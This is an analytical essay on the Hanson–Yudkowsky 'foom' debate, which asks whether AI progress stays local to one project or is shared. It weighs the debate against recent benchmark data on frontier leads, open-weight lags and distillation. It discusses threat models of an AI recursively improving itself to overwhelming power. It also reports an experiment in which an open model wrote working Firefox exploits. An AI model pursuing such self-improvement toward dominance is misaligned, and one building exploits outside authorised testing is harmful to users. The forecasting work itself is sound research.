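# Is AI progress local or distributed? Hanson's 2008 claim tested on large language models

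## What Hanson and Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

In the AI-foom debate, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how machines will come to surpass human ability, mostly in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, which then hoped to build a self-improving AI. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

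"Foom" was their word for an AI's very fast rise to overwhelming capability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined this taking weeks or hours, after which the AI could produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He remarked that most critics disputed that the rise would be fast, while Hanson disputed that it would be local. Progress is local if one project pulls far ahead of all others, mainly through improvements it makes and keeps to itself. It is distributed if gains spread among many developers through trade, copying and shared standards, so that none gets far ahead.

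Hanson saw animal brains, humans, farming and industry as earlier jumps in the rate of growth. He thought another jump might come within a century and leave the world economy doubling every week to month. A very fast AI boom would therefore not refute his view, so long as many firms shared in it.

In "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI "will suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Yudkowsky's reply in the comments did not dispute that estimate and objected only to his getting credit for the idea, which he traced to I. J. Good. The scenario excludes computer emulations of human brains, which Hanson expected to arrive first, and a company that led its rivals by a year or two would fall far short of it.

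### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with "Fund UberTool?", in which a venture capitalist reads the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. Tool A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers, round after round, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

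The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a team that tried it for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of builders and users.

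Engelbart's failure is weak evidence because it is only one case, and he never claimed that his team could take over the world. Still, he had the right vision years before almost anyone else, as well as a loop of self-improvement, and neither gave him a lasting lead.

### What makes competitors unequal

"Friendliness Factors" moved the question to ordinary competition. Several firms race to make the next lawn mower or cell phone: how much better will the best one be than the second best? Hanson listed fifteen factors. Five of them matter most for AI:

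- Resource variance: the more competitors differ in money, staff or equipment, the more their results differ.
- Cumulative advantage: the more a past win helps a firm to win again, the further resources drift apart.
- Lumpy design: if quality hangs on a few crucial choices, one firm can get them right while the rest get them wrong. With many small choices, luck averages out. (For n independent choices of equal weight, the spread of the average shrinks like one over the square root of n.)
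- Information leaks: the more rivals learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it.
- Shared standards: firms that build in similar ways can understand a leak and use it.

The other ten are the ease of grabbing a resource first, the number of competitors, the effort they put in, their need for each other's inputs, legal barriers to sharing, antitrust action, deals to share gains, the supply of separate niches, the sensitivity of demand to quality, and network effects.

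Hanson thought the results of major transitions had become more equal over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and proposed additions, including structure variance (how differently the competitors are designed) and recursivity (how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input). He thought that these factors, along with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The mouse made Engelbart's engineers more productive but did not change the brains that did the designing, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the designer. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage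 than teams of human toolmakers.

### Why Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay put

Yudkowsky modeled self-improvement on nuclear chain reactions. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting the first. The total is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit.

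Yudkowsky also gave a small model of the feedback. If human researchers think at a constant speed, computing power y grows as e^t. If the researchers instead run on the computers they build, the equation becomes dy/dt = e^y. Its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky expected growth of this shape only for as long as hardware would otherwise have kept improving. Hanson objected that anyone can get infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. The model describes a whole civilisation, so it bears on how fast progress is but not on who gets it.

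Yudkowsky made a separate argument for locality in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". If two AIs see an apple for the first time, he argued, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages. Even AIs running the same source code would need a special language to trade what they had learned, and AIs of different design would face a far higher barrier. He pointed out that in 2008 a programmer could get databases of examples, such as stored chess games, but nobody sold learned knowledge that could be plugged into a new system. It was easier to learn everything again from the raw data, and cheaper computing would make relearning easier still.

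Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in code. He argued that an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. Clever enough AIs might find a way to translate such changes, but he thought the takeoff should have begun by then. AIs that understand one another's algorithms well enough to adapt them can already do AI theory, and an AI that can do AI theory can redesign itself.

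The post also says what he would count as success and failure. He allowed three paths:

- Programmers with partial insight build a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster. It passes k = 1, climbs to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and fooms.
- Programmers build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot handle AI theory. Human researchers push it along fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability. The mind either uses huge amounts of hardware already or gains little from more.
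- Programmers with deep insight build a mind that modifies itself in provably safe steps.

Yudkowsky thought the smooth path unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. It is also the path most like the early history of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, when developers improved the models version by version on very large amounts of hardware.

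He ruled out three other outcomes. The first was a self-modifying AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. The second was a mind that humans push smoothly through that level and beyond while it still lacks insight into its own workings. The third was an economy of many specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and foom only as a collective. This last was his summary of Hanson's view, and he warned that he might have it wrong. The smooth path he allowed and the one he ruled out diverge only around the level of a very smart human, so an observer watching weaker systems cannot tell which one the field is on.

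Yudkowsky added that humans would not be safe even if AIs did share everything, because the AIs could trade improvements with each other but nobody could install them in a biological brain. His case for danger therefore did not rest only on locality.

### Architecture against content

Hanson answered three days later with "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies nearly always start in many different forms and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail were among the forms that did not become standard. As people learn what works, scale and network effects lock in the popular approach, and firms compete on small variations around it. Hanson attributed the incompatible designs that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences to visionaries and academics. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards.

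The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson reduced the dispute to architecture and content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is its many small modular features. He argued that if most developers use common architectures, share content, and make better AIs mainly by adding more and better content, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project racing vastly ahead. A local foom requires that architecture be powerful and that one project find powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty deep insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough. In AI research he saw endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems with far too little content.

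Hanson explained in the comments that by "content" he meant anything within an architecture that helps it to focus attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. By that definition, nearly everything a neural network learns in training is content, which makes his position easier to defend today and harder to test.

### Claims that have since come due

Both men said things in 2008 that look bad now. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. Language models come close to doing that. The best defence of Hanson is that their data is not raw, because people wrote most of it. He also said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of the vast human stock of content. Training on a large share of all human writing does that, though nothing in his posts suggests that he expected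 it to be so easy.

Hanson did worse on Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat's team was entering by hand as logical statements. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was even roughly right. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in the database with random symbols to test what the system could still do. He thought it could do almost nothing. By 2011, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc's content might be too limited or in the wrong format. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's forecasts, concludes that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since the most advanced systems do not need it.

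The same review judges Hanson clearly right about sharing. Developers have converged on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Several readers disputed the verdict in the comments. One pointed out that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky's view predicts. Another thought it close to impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge directly, although one can train on the other's outputs. These objections weaken Hanson's picture of AIs trading learned content, but Yudkowsky was still wrong about whether architectures would converge.

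Yudkowsky was also wrong about neural networks. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he recalled being asked whether he used them and answering, "I think emphatically not." In the same essay he mocked a plan to estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer to match, and run the best available neural network on it, which is roughly what developers went on to do. Elsewhere in the debate, he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Hanson argued in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as one of Hanson's best calls and rates his overall record slightly above Yudkowsky's, but acknowledges that a different weighting could make them equal.

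### How they restated their views

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32, and support for his own fell from 40 to 33.

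Section 3.9 of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) states the issue most carefully. He asks why the leading nation does not pull steadily away from the rest if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

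Yudkowsky drew two extremes from this. At the local extreme, a few secretive projects run incompatible systems, and one of them finds an improvement that takes it past k = 1. A rival only seven days behind can then no longer catch up, because the leader has improved too much in those days. At the global extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, selling an innovation pays better than hiding it, and laggards use cheap knowledge to catch up. Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very high returns on self-improvement. If a trick brings superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a competitor is unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. But he said he had shifted significantly towards the global extreme because of Hanson's argument about convergence and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster by sharing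 algorithms.

The argument resumed in 2017 after Google's DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used one neural network and no human games. It reached superhuman strength after three days of play against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side because it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and because a single laboratory had built it without parts from a wide market of suppliers. Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another of these. For him, the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said the best evidence on that question would be how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be. Hanson's point about breadth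 seems right for a program that only plays Go.

It is a weaker defence against language models, which are broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, observed that much of the essay also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, where a simple standard architecture and a great deal of computing beat more specialised methods. Yudkowsky went further in a later discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, saying that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", since GPT-3 generalised more, with less architectural complexity, than he had argued for. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear forecast of this in the 2008 posts. The axis is also odd because it puts simple architecture and vast human content at opposite ends, and GPT-3 had both. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the enormous amounts of computing involved reflected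 the cognitive limits of researchers more than any basic fact about computer science.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Hanson said his view would shift if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would also shift it.

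### Four tests

Waiting to see whether a foom happens is a poor way to settle this. If Hanson put the probability at 1% in 2008 and Yudkowsky put it at 10%, the absence of a foom would favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 to 0.90). A foom would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of ten, but it might then be too late for the result to be useful.

Evidence from before any foom is better, but it can settle only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky expected the real acceleration to begin once an AI could do AI theory, and he allowed for smooth progress until then, so a close race between weaker systems is only weak evidence against him. Hanson's claim has no such threshold, so a large and lasting lead at any stage would count against it. We can check early on whether the conditions behind each forecast hold. Yudkowsky accepted in 2017 that information about the speed and generality of AI can arrive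 before self-improvement does. We can draw four tests from what the two men wrote.

1. Does any project get far ahead? Hanson expected rivals to stay within reach of the leader. Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the others behind, at the latest once takeoff begins. The trend matters as much as the size of the lead, since even seven days would be enough on his account if the lead were growing fast.

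2. Do developers share architecture and content? Hanson expected both to spread, through leaks, standards and trade. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to block both. The answers for architecture and for content can differ, as the quarrel over the 2023 verdict shows.

3. Do gains come from a few large insights or many small ones? In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights separated AI from the human level, and perhaps only one or two. Hanson thought that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large. A large insight helps to produce a local lead only if its finder can keep it, so the result here means little without the result on sharing.

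4. Does a lead feed itself? This is recursivity, and it is where the two men understood each other least. It is not enough that AI speeds up AI research. If every developer has similar AI helpers, all of them speed up together, and the result is the fast but distributed growth that Hanson thought possible. For Yudkowsky to be right, the leader's AI must speed up the leader's own research by more than rivals can gain from copying the results and from AI of their own.

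## Measurements of who leads and how far behind the others are

To tell whether any project has got far ahead, we need a measure that works across several years of models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) into one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't cover the whole period because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it.

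*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), explains it for outsiders. Each model has one unknown capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose C equals D should score 50%, and a benchmark with a steep slope sharply separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

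The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about four months.

### Who has led since GPT-4

| Top ECI score from | Developer | Leading models | Length of lead |
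|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 days |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 days |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 days |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 days |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 days |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 216 days |
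| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | about 12 weeks |
| early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | about 9 weeks |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 26 days by 5 December |

OpenAI has held the top score for about four-fifths of this period, Anthropic for about a sixth, and Google DeepMind for 39 days. No other company has held it.

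GPT-4 led for a year, longer than any other single model. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to the summer of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. This count tracks models rather than companies, and in eight of the 17 changes one OpenAI model overtook another.

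The size of the lead matters more than how often it changed hands. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 started about 16 points above any other company's model. In December 2024 o1 started 7.5 points above the best model from another company, and in August 2025 GPT-5 started only 3 points above. GPT-5.5 Pro opened a lead of nearly 6 points in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 opened one of about 5 points in November. The leads of 2026 are therefore larger than GPT-5's in 2025, a change in the direction Yudkowsky would expect. But Anthropic eliminated GPT-5.5 Pro's lead in 47 days. Part of that lead also depended on counting only models that were on sale. Anthropic had already given selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, less than a point below GPT-5.5 Pro.

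Google DeepMind's recent releases show how quickly a company can narrow the gap with the leaders. In early September 2026 it released a model that scored 157, about twelve points below GPT-6 Astra. By 13 October it had publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first that month at 169.

Many of these leads are too small to be sure of. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, ending its year at the top, when the uncertainty on each score was several points either way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, but a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

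The ranking also depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that by 17 November Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two on the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Fable 5.2 first on the firm's own index, though GPT-6.2 Astra leads its tests of robotics and 3D design. Nine days later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of high-value professional work.

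A result in mathematics also suggests how close the top two are. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, also on his blog, called it the year's most important result in the field so far. The companies may have found their proofs further apart than the release dates suggest, because a company with an unpublished proof has every reason to publish when a rival does.

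### How to compute a lag

A gap in points is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't use the index, so most analysts convert it into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is suited to comparing models from different years. Raschka measures the time between the day an open-weight model's parameters became public and the first day a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) had reached the same score.

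Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Averages over every day in a period are therefore longer than lags measured on release days, and the two are easy to confuse.

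Raschka's other release-day figures for the lag are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), 130 for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 95 for Kimi K3 (summer 2026) and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Two days later Ergo's lag was 177 days. There is no clear trend in them.

The estimated lag can depend more on the index than on the model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. These estimates are ranges because Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex (February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March), and the lag can be counted from either release. scaling01 prefers the ECI because the Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers are strong.

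These backward-looking lags all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Forecasts of how long the follower will need to match today's leader can be quite different. In scaling01's central estimates, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would need 8.6 and 8.8 months to match Mythos Preview.

### Open models against closed ones

Open-weight models should be considered separately because anyone can run them. Once one matches an earlier leading model, any developer can use that level of capability.

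In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind the leading model since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the estimate for 2026 alone and found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the ECI each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

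This rule favors followers, since a model can lose 19 of 20 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. I think six months is the better estimate of how long open models take to catch up in the ordinary sense.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer than the headline figure. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Mantell and Stewart translate this into a lag of six to seven months. By then the leaders had reached 171. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A model half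 a year behind can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe another Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

### Chinese developers against American ones

Open models and Chinese models are overlapping groups that people often conflate. Nearly all of the very best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest Qwen models private, and OpenAI and Amazon have both released open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026.

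Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in 2022 some experts put the American lead over China at three years or more. After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The Intelligence Index gave this some support at the time, but on the ECI, scaling01's fitted trends put Chinese developers about six months behind, with no sign that they would catch up. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, which is higher than scaling01's provisional 155.5 but still between the same two OpenAI models, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds.

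Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may partly explain why these lags are so short.

### Public and private tests

Nearly all of these figures rest partly on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, separates 9 public benchmarks from 8 private ones. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every 5% of the score and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model crosses it. Across about 110 crossings, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The difference was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

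Public tests can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The questions, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data, so a model partly remembers the answers. Developers can also choose training changes that raise the published score even if they help with nothing else. The leaders can do both too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and, the study suggests, less need to impress people with benchmark scores. The study speculates that the lag on real work is longer still.

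Some of the study's biases may instead make open models look further behind than they are. Testers of private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which the study counts as private. The study also credits a new open model with every old threshold that no open model had crossed before. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one test, the reply was that the model itself was less far behind but had closed a ten-month-old gap. The 8 to 10 months is therefore the average age of the gaps that open models close, which is somewhat longer than the best open model's lag at its smallest. The contrast between public and private tests is more convincing than either number, since the study treats both alike.

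### Whether money buys a place at the top

Meta has had more money to spend than almost any other developer and has never led. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the ECI, one point below the leader. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, nearly 12 points below the leader. Meta then put about $14 billion into the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work, and began a new series of models. The first, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, six points below the leader. Muse Spark 1.2 was seven points below in August.

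Meta recovered much less in time than in points. Raschka's method, applied to the ECI, puts Llama 4 Maverick almost seven months behind at release and Muse Spark 1.2 six months behind. Meta did better in coding agents, a valuable area. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found Muse Spark 1.3 about level with Astra as a coding agent, at around 67 points, against 70 for Fable 5.1.

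Epoch AI roughly estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. By these estimates, xAI used over seven times as much computing for a lower-scoring model. Money seems necessary for staying near the frontier, but it has not put Meta or xAI in the lead.

### How many developers are near the frontier

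In Epoch AI's scores for mid-August 2026, Anthropic (162.5) and OpenAI (161.7) led. Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 155 and 157.5, roughly five to six months behind. Z.ai scored 152, and France's Mistral scored 142.5, a level OpenAI had passed twenty months earlier. Google DeepMind has since rejoined the leaders, so three companies are now at or close to the frontier and about five more are within roughly half a year of it. The Chinese companies in the second group would probably appear further behind on private tests.

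Eight companies are few compared with the large community of builders and users that Hanson contrasted with Engelbart's team, but they are enough for the kind of race he described in "Friendliness Factors". The leads among released models have been short enough to fit his view well. The longest on record was about a year, in 2023.

Because so few companies are near the top, keeping the lead short depends on one or two rivals keeping up, so the lead could grow more easily than Hanson's picture suggests. But even without Anthropic, OpenAI would have led the next company in August by only 4.4 points, or just under four months.

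## How an advance at one developer reaches the others

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, partly by finding the same advances themselves. Advances also reach them through published papers, people who change employers, downloadable weights, and distillation.

### Papers, people and weights

The transformer spread through a paper that eight Google researchers published in 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier language models read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. A transformer language model can draw directly on every earlier word, and in training it can process a whole text in parallel, which suits modern chips. OpenAI based its first GPT model on the transformer a year later, and later GPT models and the Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models all descend from the same design.

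Models from different developers have converged even in their details. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes an architecture close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published about half a year earlier. Moonshot mainly changed quantities, such as the number of specialised sub-networks, which it raised from 256 to 384. Hanson predicted this pattern in "Shared AI Wins".

Anthropic, founded in 2021 largely by people from OpenAI, is the clearest case of knowledge moving with people. Its founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out OpenAI's scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing, data and parameters). Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model from outside OpenAI to pass GPT-4. Anthropic also raised billions of dollars, so it is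 unclear how much of this came from what the founders already knew. Hiring alone is not enough. In 2025 Meta recruited Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT, along with other OpenAI researchers, and it was still about six months behind in August 2026.

Weights carry content as well as architecture, because they hold what a model learned in training. Developers reuse them heavily. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, traced 770 models on a public leaderboard back to only 211 base models. In January 2025, DeepSeek took Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and trained them to reason. Companies at the frontier still train their own models from scratch, so the objection that AI developers rarely reuse old systems is most accurate for them.

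### From o1 to R1 to s1

The spread of reasoning models illustrates several of these channels. When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, it disclosed that it had taught the model to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. It also disclosed that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more thinking time. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

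OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, the reward or the cost. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but had to work out for themselves how to train such a model.

DeepSeek published one 130 days later. It started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and had the model write a group of answers to each question. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran the code. The training favored answers that scored above their group's average. Each answer's score was (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71% without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples and further training to produce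 R1, which scored 79.8%, level with the version of o1 then on sale.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper that even described two failed approaches. A later version of the paper, in *Nature*, reported that the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model. Both figures are based on rental prices for the chips and exclude salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs.

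It is disputed how much of this DeepSeek worked out for itself. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute alleged in testimony to a House committee that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model included some text those models had written. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek probably had to rediscover the reinforcement learning method.

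Less than two weeks after R1, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) published *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, which described a far cheaper next step. They narrowed 59,000 questions to 1,000 and collected reasoning and answers from a Google model that showed its reasoning. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which is about seven chip-hours, or perhaps $20 at rental prices. Qwen's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers inserted the word "Wait" each time the model began to end its reasoning early. The preview version of o1 had scored 45%.

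The $20 covers only the last step in making the reasoning model. Google had already paid for the teacher model, and Alibaba for the base model.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", in the terms used by Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body. The usual procedure has four steps:

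1. The developer collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training reduces the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote.

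A company that owns both models can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text. An outsider usually gets only the text, but can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

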